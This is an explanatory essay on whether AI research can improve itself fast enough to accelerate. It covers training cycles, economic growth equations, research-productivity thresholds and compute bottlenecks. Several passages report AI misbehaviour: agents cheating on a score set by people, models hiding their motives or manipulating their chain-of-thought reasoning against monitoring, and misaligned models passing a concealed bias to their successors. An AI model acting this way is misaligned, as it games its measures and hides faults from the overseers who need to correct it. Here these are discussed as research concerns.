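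The next step is training, the only one for which Chan and colleagues give a duration. Frontier runs can take three months or more. Adding chips or improving efficiency could shorten a run, but a laboratory that uses a fourfold gain entirely for speed gets the old level of capability in a quarter of the time. To get a better model, it has to use some of the gain to increase capability instead.

The laboratory would then verify that the new model was better and safe to use. Anthropic bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. According to Freedom Bunker, he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

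Deployment inside the laboratory could take about a day, since it mostly means loading the model onto chips that are already running. Even moving to a new type of chip has become quick. Brown said that Mythos got Claude running on AMD's processors in three days with almost no human help, and that this kind of work used to take dozens of engineers months.

With these rough figures, and verification that fills the waiting period, one generation would look like this:

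| Step | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propose changes | 1 day | 1 day |
| Test them at small scale | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Train the model | 13 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Verify it | 2 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Deploy it inside the laboratory | 1 day | 1 day |
| Whole generation | About 19 weeks | About 30 weeks |
| Generations per year | 2.7 | 1.7 |

Training takes up about two-thirds of the shorter cycle. Even if AI researchers could propose and test ideas in no time, the laboratory would complete only 3.4 generations a year instead of 2.7. Under full recursive self-improvement, much of any acceleration would therefore have to come from larger jumps between generations or from shorter training runs.

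Laboratories could avoid part of this limit by repeatedly training the same model further instead of starting from scratch. Chan and colleagues consider this possible but don't know how far it could go. A laboratory could also start research on the next generation while the current one is still training. It would then release models more often, but the research would rely on the older model, so each improvement would take longer to benefit the research.

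### What is the "self"?

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. Today's agents are copies of a model with the same training, so they tend to settle on the same tasks and ideas. He compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes a howl. He also argues that any loop needs a signal to improve against and something to change that signal when it stops being useful. He thinks models can't yet produce equally good signals for every layer of their own design.

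In this process, a model helps to produce another model with different parameters, using the laboratory's chips, data and tests, so strictly speaking no model improves itself. It is more accurate to say that the laboratory as a whole improves. It has been getting better at making models for years, with people working in it. Full recursive self-improvement means removing those people, and Salvaggio's question then becomes what the laboratory would lose without them.

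AI that improves itself might lose variety, but this looks fixable. Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents made much more progress when each had a different starting point. Experiments also bring in new information, so the system doesn't learn only from its own output. But people wrote those starting points, and nobody has shown that agents could keep supplying equally useful ones over many generations. Salvaggio himself says that providing the variety is "not an impossible task".

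Replacing people's judgement about what to measure would be harder. An agent that chooses its own score may pick one that is easy to raise, and the weak-to-strong agents cheated even on a score that people had set. Chan and colleagues reply that AI research is unusually well suited to automation, because agents can test whether a change speeds up their own progress. Such tests work for training speed, but they help much less in deciding what the next model should be good at.

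### Do people still have to check the results?

Favaro and Clark expect people to move into oversight and verification. Full recursive self-improvement might still require their work, depending on what they are checking.

AI systems could do much of the work of checking whether a new model is more capable, but they might wrongly conclude that it is. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI gets better at optimising AI research benchmarks without improving much at other economically valuable tasks. If those gains were enough to keep improving the research, the loop could continue, but people outside AI research would notice much less.

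Checking whether a new model is safe is harder, and it is becoming harder still. OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Pachocki says this monitoring is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise those messages in training, and supervision may teach a model to hide its motives. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress.

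A lack of confidence holds back a laboratory only if it decides to wait, whereas a shortage of chips holds it back regardless. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the model's alignment, but a less cautious competitor could carry on. The difficulty of verification therefore gives little reason to expect that laboratories will keep people involved, even though it is a strong argument for doing so.

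### Are today's architectures enough?

Favaro and Clark's uncertainty about whether current methods can produce research taste applies here too. Salvaggio sees no reason to assume that training models on problems with checkable answers has also given them the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. Pachocki partly agrees, saying that current algorithms generally improve easily measured capabilities faster than others.

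One answer is that today's architecture only has to produce a system good enough to find the next architecture. A system built on that one could then find the one after it. Chan and colleagues count new paradigms among the software advances that could drive an intelligence explosion.

This answer fails if finding the next architecture requires the very ability that current models lack. The loop would then stop until people found a way forward. Pachocki's history of AI gives some reason for optimism. In his account, capabilities have kept rising with compute, and new algorithms have mostly turned up along the way. But people found those algorithms, so this history can't show that AI systems would have found them.

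### How misalignment could grow

Good said the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted on Bookmate). In a chain of machines, each would also have to pass that docility on to the next. Suppose a model is slightly biased towards results that look good over results that are good. If it writes some of its successor's training data and grades some of the successor's answers, the successor may learn a stronger form of the same bias and become better at hiding it. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" their successors in this way, while people doing less of the research would lose the expertise to notice. If a fault affected one action in 1,000 and became 1.5 times as common with each generation, it would affect nearly 6 per cent of actions after ten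 generations. If each generation instead removed half of what it inherited, the rate would fall to about one in a million. A laboratory would need to know which was happening, but the difference could be very hard to measure in the first generation or two, especially if the models were also learning to conceal the fault.

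## Do research gains outrun the rising difficulty of new ideas?

Handing research to AI systems would speed it up, but the gain would fade if new ideas became harder to find more quickly than the systems improved at finding them. Economists have studied the same question in other industries for decades, and Cunningham and colleagues add AI to the standard economic equation.

### Jones's equation

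In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a simple description of how research produces growth. In the AI version, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *L* is the amount of research labour:

yearly improvement in *A* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

The exponent λ describes what extra researchers contribute. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*:

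growth rate of *A* = *L*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Suppose both exponents are 1, and a laboratory's 1,000 researchers are improving efficiency fast enough to double it in a year. Once efficiency has doubled, the same 1,000 researchers produce only half the growth rate. The laboratory needs 2,000 researchers to restore the old rate, and 4,000 after the next doubling.

Past ideas affect the search for new ones, so this equation already contains a feedback loop. The loop's strength is the elasticity of new progress with respect to *A*, which equals 1 − β. Growth speeds up without more researchers only if this elasticity exceeds 1. β would then have to be negative, meaning each discovery made the next one easier. Economists who have measured the elasticity in other industries find it well below 1. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find that past ideas alone don't make progress accelerate.

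### Adding AI

Cunningham and colleagues then add AI capability, *C*, which depends on algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Capability, like labour, is an input to research, so better algorithms produce better models, which help find better algorithms. The strength of this core loop is the product of two elasticities. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.4 per cent, the loop's strength is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

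The total elasticity of new progress with respect to existing efficiency is the direct effect of past ideas plus the core loop:

total elasticity = (1 − β) + strength of the core loop

Progress accelerates on its own if the total exceeds 1, which happens when the core loop is stronger than β. AI's help with research therefore has to outweigh the rising difficulty of new ideas. A loop of 0.8 is too weak if β is 1, but if β is 0.7, the total is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, and progress accelerates even though ideas are still getting harder to find.

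Here is how long successive doublings of efficiency would take if the first took a year and the laboratory never got another researcher or chip:

| Total elasticity | Months for each doubling | Course of progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 … | Slows down |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 … | Keeps accelerating |

In the last row, the doublings come so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after about 41 months, which is impossible. In practice, the elasticities would fall as the laboratory ran short of chips, data or possible improvements, so a total above 1 might produce only a temporary spurt.

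### Why the regimes don't match the three scenarios

The condition for acceleration treats outside inputs as fixed, but real laboratories keep hiring people and buying chips. In the example with 1,000 researchers, there was no AI and the total elasticity was zero, yet efficiency would double every year as long as the number of researchers also doubled every year. AI's recent history looks much like this, with steady exponential progress and rapidly growing inputs.

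A total below 1 therefore doesn't imply the stall in Anthropic's essay. Progress would slow only if outside inputs grew more slowly too, and even then it would slow gradually. Compounding gains could occur whether the total is above or below 1, since the condition doesn't concern who chooses the research directions.

Full recursive self-improvement could also occur with the total above or below 1. If AI systems did all the research and the total were below 1, the growth of the chip supply would determine how fast they improved over the long run. Better models also bring in revenue that pays for more chips, which adds another, slower loop to the total.

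### Three factors to measure

Nobody can observe the total elasticity directly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort. They can then write the condition as a product of three factors, each of which someone could in principle measure:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

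The return to research is λ ÷ β. If progress has been steady, this equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale. The return is 1 if a laboratory triples both its effort and its efficiency in the same year, and one half if it needs nine times the effort to triple its efficiency.

A laboratory with a return of 1 needs twice the research effort to maintain the same growth rate each time its efficiency doubles. If that doubling produces a better model that raises research effort by 50 per cent with the same people and chips, the laboratory has 1.5 times its original effort but needs double, so it has to raise effort by another third with more people or chips. If the better model doubled research effort instead, the laboratory could maintain the pace without adding either. With anything more than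 a doubling, progress would accelerate.

### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They assume that research effort also triples, because staff at frontier laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's AI computing capacity about 3.3-fold. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a return to research of 1.

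They estimate the third factor from Epoch AI's data on models' ECI scores and training compute. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency would add the same. They measure capability as the exponential of the ECI, which makes the elasticity about 6.5.

They say there is almost no evidence on the second factor, so they work out how large it would have to be. With the other two factors at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

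The threshold is more demanding than it may sound because the increases have to compound. Over the 4.5 points that come with a doubling of efficiency, they must roughly double research productivity.

### The 9 per cent estimate

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the period since coding agents appeared. Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. They assume that AI gave researchers no uplift at the start of the period and a fourfold uplift at the end, the figure from Anthropic's March 2026 staff poll. A fourfold uplift over 16 points works out to a compound productivity gain of 9 per cent per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold uplift.

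At 9 per cent per point, the product of the three factors is about 0.56, so doubling efficiency would raise research productivity by nearly half. On these figures, AI was contributing a lot to its own progress in mid-2026 but could not have sustained an acceleration alone.

The estimate is probably too high as an average for the period. Kwa's central estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift at Anthropic would give only 6 per cent per point. Even if the uplift were fourfold, the figure would be less than 4 per cent if AI progress sped up only 1.75 times, as Greenblatt estimates. The calculation also mixes two models, because the staff were describing their work with Mythos Preview but the ECI score is for Opus 4.8.

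A second way to estimate how much research effort rises with capability gives an even lower answer. It treats a better model as equivalent to more copies of the old one. Older estimates imply that one extra ECI point is equivalent to about 15 to 30 per cent more copies. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems that do research gives the effect on total research effort. No laboratory has published that share. If it were a tenth, each ECI point would raise research effort by 1.5 to 3 per cent, and the product of the three factors would be between 0.1 and 0.2.

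The loop would then have to become five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam estimates the same range in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. By this method, laboratories would have to spend about half their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, even at the higher value for an ECI point.

### Is the return rising?

The return over the last few points can be much higher than the average over all 16. Suppose the uplift rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first ten points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last six. The average would still be 9 per cent per point, but over the last six it would be about 18 per cent, which is above the threshold.

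Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Self-reported productivity at Anthropic doubled between Mythos 5 and the internal model of October 2026, which fits this view. If staff were right, and the newer model was less than about four and a half ECI points better, the return in those months exceeded the threshold. Informal polls can't establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but they are a good reason not to treat 9 per cent as current.

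In a note on the paper, Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider several reasons an acceleration might fade but find none of the evidence overwhelming, so they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How fast is algorithmic efficiency growing?

The threshold also depends on how quickly algorithms improve, and published estimates vary widely. The threefold figure, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, covers only pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. They also cite Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that pre-training methods improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale.

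These differences are enough to change the answer. The table keeps the assumption that research effort triples each year and varies only the growth of algorithmic efficiency:

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point | Product of the three factors if the gain is 9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5× | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 |
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
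| 3× | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5× | 1.14 | 14% | 0.64 |
| 10× | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

In the last row, the acceleration is already self-sustaining. That row deserves little weight, because research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 OpenAI report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If running AI researchers took 5 per cent of research spending and kept growing at that pace, total effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year. Even with tenfold algorithmic gains, the product would be about 0.86.

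Gundlach and colleagues also found a gap between small and large models. If new methods help large models most, some of the measured progress depends on training compute continuing to grow. Doubling algorithmic efficiency on a fixed stock of chips might then add fewer than 4.5 ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more hopeful explanation for the gap, that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because their companies kept getting more chips. With a fixed supply, they might look for methods that suit smaller training runs, as university researchers already do to some extent.

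### What a loop below 1 can do

A product of 0.56 still has a large effect while outside inputs keep growing. Each gain in efficiency produces another 0.56 times as large, and so on, and the series adds up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original gain. If outside inputs kept tripling every year and the three factors stayed the same, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow about 12-fold a year instead of threefold.

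METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate is therefore compatible with a loop gain well below 1. More chips could also explain part of the speed-up. In *Iron Makes Iron*, Ball mentions some sceptics who point out that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

### After full automation

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) assume that AI already does all the research and that the number of chips is fixed, and ask whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating.

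In the simplest illustration, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time, because the number of researchers doubles each time.

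Outside this illustration, they use *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* defines *r* equivalently, using growth rates, which makes it the same quantity as the return to research. Several of their estimates come from Epoch AI, whose *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* discusses the same two outcomes under the names "foom" and "fizzle".

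For computer vision the central estimate of *r* is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It is 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs. Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate because different kinds of software improvement multiply together, and because new capabilities matter as well as efficiency. Each adjustment perhaps doubles the estimate, giving a range of about 1 to 4. They cut this to between 0.5 and 2 because a laboratory with a fixed number of chips couldn't expand its experiments as laboratories have in the past.

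Progress could be fast even if it eventually fizzles out. If software's first doubling took a month and *r* were 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in under a year before progress became much slower. If *r* were 3, the four doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

Eth and Davidson sound much more confident of an acceleration than Cunningham and colleagues, mostly because they consider a different stage of automation. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the research workforce, so the second and third factors multiply to 1 and only the return to research matters. In mid-2026 people still did much of the work, and those two factors multiplied to about 0.56. A return of 1 would therefore put the loop well short of the threshold in 2026 and exactly at it after full automation.

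The main disagreement is over the size of the return. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate it from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, and they give compute two-thirds of the weight in research input. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the return was about 0.96. Holding compute fixed removes that two-thirds and cuts the return to about 0.3. The same adjustment also puts all their other estimates below 1.

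That adjustment assumes labour can partly replace compute. Acceleration would be harder still if the two were strong complements. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines this possibility.

The data behind all these estimates are poor. Researchers often use the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort, which misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for instance, use residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also doubt that Jones's equation works in extreme cases. With enough researchers, it would allow unlimited progress in five minutes, but real researchers have to wait for their experiments to finish.

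Doubling the AI workforce also doesn't necessarily double the amount of useful research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the lower branches. One METR experiment fits this picture. An agent trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, much sooner than people's did. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that running more of today's agents would soon add little. But this was a single run, and a stronger model might find harder improvements.

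On this evidence, the upper half of Eth and Davidson's range looks too optimistic. It depends heavily on their two upward adjustments, which are judgements about things that nobody has measured well. The lower half of the range is plausible, and it includes both a fizzle and a return of exactly 1.

### Losses, delays and other laboratories

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same contest with a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

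reproduction number = (potential gain in research productivity × share that reaches the next model) ÷ rate at which further progress gets harder

Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1, and shrink if it is below 1. When capability is measured as the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, the number is mathematically the same as the product of the three factors. Burtsev's main addition is the share of the potential gain that reaches the next model. AI systems may propose good changes that a laboratory never reviews, tests or builds in. If the potential gain is 1.5, progress gets harder at a rate of 1, and 60 per cent of the gain reaches the next model, the number is 0.9. Raising that share to 80 per cent would make it 1.2. A laboratory could therefore raise the number above 1 by clearing a backlog of reviews, without a more capable model.

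Burtsev also includes the delay between an improvement and its effect on later research. A longer delay slows the acceleration but does not change the threshold. With a reproduction number of 2, an extra gain can at most double in each development cycle, however much research a laboratory does. With Anthropic's 14-day wait in the earlier sketch, there are 2.7 cycles a year, so such a gain could grow up to 6.5-fold in a year. With a 90-day wait, there are 1.7 cycles, so it could grow up to 3.2-fold.

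Laboratories can also accelerate together even if none could alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's published methods, shared tools or departing staff. Their combined number is 1.1. A calibration based on Anthropic alone could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

Burtsev doesn't estimate the reproduction number. The paper's scenarios use illustrative values, so their dates aren't forecasts. In the baseline, which has no feedback, artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broadly competent AI, is 24 years away and superintelligence takes another 72. With strong feedback, AGI arrives after four and a half years and superintelligence less than six months later. Feedback too weak to sustain itself still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years.

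### What laboratories could publish

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found that laboratories don't systematically report how much of their research they have automated. Nor do they report how much compute goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Cunningham and colleagues have drawn up a wish list of figures that they think companies could feasibly share. These would help most with the three factors:

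| What laboratories could publish | What it would help to estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Growth of algorithmic efficiency |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers, year by year | Growth of research effort, and how much a better model adds to it |
| Productivity of researchers randomly assigned to older or newer models | How much a better model adds to research effort |
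| Gains from new methods at several model sizes | Whether better algorithms help as much as more training compute |

Spending on AI researchers may be the most useful item, because it is relevant to two of the factors. OpenAI's 100-fold increase is hard to interpret without it, since the share of research compute could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, and the second rise would matter far more.

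Randomized comparisons would be better evidence than staff polls. METR's pilot, in which people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6, shows that such comparisons are feasible. Dividing the gain by the difference between the models' ECI scores would give a figure to compare with the 15 per cent threshold, but the test would have to cover much more of the research than one task with a clear score. To learn how much compute holds researchers back, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

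Laboratories would have to repeat these measurements for each new model, because the return is probably changing quickly. Rising benchmark scores can't replace the measurements, since more chips and people can produce fast progress even when the loop is weak. Conversely, Burtsev points out that a loop that has just crossed the threshold may at first look like ordinary progress.

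## Can AI researchers make up for scarce computing power?

A laboratory that had automated its research could add AI researchers much faster than it could add chips, so many of the researchers might have to wait to test their ideas. The wait would matter less if better researchers needed fewer or smaller experiments.

If AI researchers couldn't make up for scarce computing power, a chip shortage would also slow the discovery of better algorithms, making a stall more likely. Compounding gains would be smaller than expected from the rise in researchers' output, and full recursive self-improvement could go only as fast as laboratories obtained chips.

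### Labour and compute in one formula

Economists often describe how well one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity production function. Let *L* be research labour, human or AI, and *E* experimental compute. If the two have equal weight,

research output = (½ × *L*^ρ + ½ × *E*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, more labour can keep raising output indefinitely on the same chips. If σ is below 1, output approaches a ceiling. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *E*, which has no ceiling but rises more slowly.

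Suppose labour and compute both start at 1, and labour then rises a hundredfold while compute stays the same. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and research speeds up by a factor of (½ × 10 + ½)², or about 30. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and research speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (½ × 0.01 + ½), or just under 2.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10× labour | 100× labour | 1,000,000× labour | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
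| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 250,000× | None |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 1,000× | None |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 6× | 24× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates that with an elasticity of 0.83, even unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That would rule out limitless acceleration, but a year's progress would still take less than two weeks. A bottleneck can therefore allow a very large speed-up, depending on how far below 1 the elasticity is.

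Researchers can be essential even when adding more of them achieves little. Chan and colleagues suggest that extra AI researchers could matter a great deal because progress would probably slow dramatically with only a tenth of today's human researchers, but that doesn't follow. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is 0.5, losing nine-tenths of the researchers would cut output by 82 per cent, while having ten times as many would raise it by only 82 per cent.

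### Where the chips go

Laboratories already use most of their research compute for work other than training the models they release. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90 per cent went to experiments, broadly defined to include any training that didn't feed directly into a public product.

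Other companies show the same pattern as OpenAI. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used new evidence from the stock-market listings of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both can copy methods from richer rivals, yet they still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, so knowing what worked elsewhere evidently doesn't remove the need to experiment.

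These shares overstate how much compute goes to testing ideas, because Denain and Wu's account of the work before a final run also includes generating synthetic data and training models that companies never release. A large share also doesn't prove that experiments are irreplaceable, since companies might run many of them because they are worth the price.

A laboratory that split its computing power in the same proportions as OpenAI could run nine experiments as large as its final training run, or 9,000 at a thousandth of that size. If it had a million AI researchers, about 111 of them would have to share each of the smaller experiments. At a millionth of the size, each researcher could run nine. Much of the dispute is therefore about how small an experiment can be and still be useful for understanding a large model.

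### What laboratories' budgets imply

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from companies' past choices. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, they collected data for 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying a lot more compute per employee. If labour becomes twice as expensive relative to compute, and compute per employee rises fourfold, the elasticity is 2. If compute per employee rises by only 41 per cent, it is 0.5. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted this equation, with a separate constant for each company:

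log(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

They got an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments near the scale of the frontier model. In this version the input is the number of such experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute of its frontier training run, with a constant to allow for researchers' ability to extrapolate from smaller runs. When they added training compute to the equation to reflect this, the elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, a laboratory needs people and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra researchers without extra experiments add nothing.

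The results differ because computation got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. If the price of computation halves while the frontier training run grows tenfold, for example, a frontier-scale experiment costs five times as much. Companies were meanwhile spending a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Measured by the price of computation, compute was getting cheaper relative to researchers, so companies seem to have been replacing researchers with it. Measured by the price of a frontier experiment, it was getting more expensive and companies bought it anyway, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

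Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates in several ways, including these:

| Data | Elasticity if any compute will do | Elasticity if experiments need frontier scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, which slightly overstates the agreement. With the different compute prices, the higher estimate falls just below 1, so even the version without frontier experiments no longer clearly favours substitution.

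The data are weak in other ways. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and some of the wage data come from job advertisements and websites such as Glassdoor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The two sources probably define research and training compute differently.

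If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the estimated elasticity would not change. But if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong. They assume that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changes, so the frontier regression can show only whether headcount responded to wages and chip prices, after allowing for training compute.

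One result favours the frontier version. Adding training compute to the equation changed the elasticity enormously, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input. But 27 observations with an invented key variable can't settle much. A later paper by Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

Some forecasters have had to assume an answer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, treats compute as the limit on algorithmic progress, which excludes a software-only explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments prevents one. Both papers state these assumptions openly, but their forecasts can't count as evidence on whether the bottleneck exists.

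### Algorithms that needed scale

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that many forecasts use. Their estimate implies that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by taking modern models apart.

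Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most individual improvements had less than doubled efficiency. All those tested, together with the switch to the Transformer from an older network design called the LSTM, gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding other studies' estimates for innovations not covered by these experiments, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

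Much of the missing gain appeared in comparisons of models of different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, which took more compute. Extending the trend to the compute budget of a leading 2023 model gives a factor of 352.

Developers also changed how they split compute between a bigger model and more training text, which added another 3.7-fold gain at that scale. All other changes together contributed about 2.6-fold, bringing the total gain to 3,360-fold. The two gains that grew with scale account for 88 per cent of this total on a logarithmic scale. With about a millionth of the 2023 budget, the total gain might have been only 20-fold.

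This makes a chip shortage look worse, because the yearly gains from algorithms would probably shrink if training compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute:

capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

If *T* is stuck at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. AI researchers could invent excellent algorithms that their laboratory didn't have the computers to run.

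A thought experiment by Gundlach and colleagues also casts doubt on the historical rate of algorithmic progress. They imagine a company that keeps the same modern design, a Transformer with one later improvement, and trains it with more compute each year. Its algorithms appear to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Some of what looks like a steady series of discoveries may therefore be a few old ones producing larger gains as compute increases.

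Ho and colleagues had found little sign of such an effect. They compared models that others had published, and the newer ones also tended to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of time and scale. Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments, but on models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so applying their results to 2023 requires a long extrapolation. When they varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer trends by 25 per cent either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. They studied no innovations after 2023, so the results don't cover recent reinforcement learning.

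Cunningham and colleagues consider the controlled experiments conclusive evidence that scale mattered, but the experiments are weaker evidence of exactly how much. Laboratories short of chips might still turn to methods that suit small training runs.

### Getting more from each experiment

Researchers can often predict how a large model will behave from small ones, using formulas called scaling laws. Chan and colleagues cite two well-known examples as evidence that extrapolation from very small scales already works, and think that further research could improve it. But one of these examples, the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, was wrong, partly because their models were too small. Any company that followed it would have trained large models inefficiently. Correcting the error produced the 3.7-fold gain.

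Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments are encouraging on this point. The post-2017 improvements they tested helped models of different sizes about equally, so a small experiment would have measured the benefit correctly. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, but they could detect that growth by comparing tiny models of several sizes. However, they knew what to look for, and they warn that some methods might do worse at small scale and help only at larger scale. A laboratory that relied on small tests could easily discard such a method.

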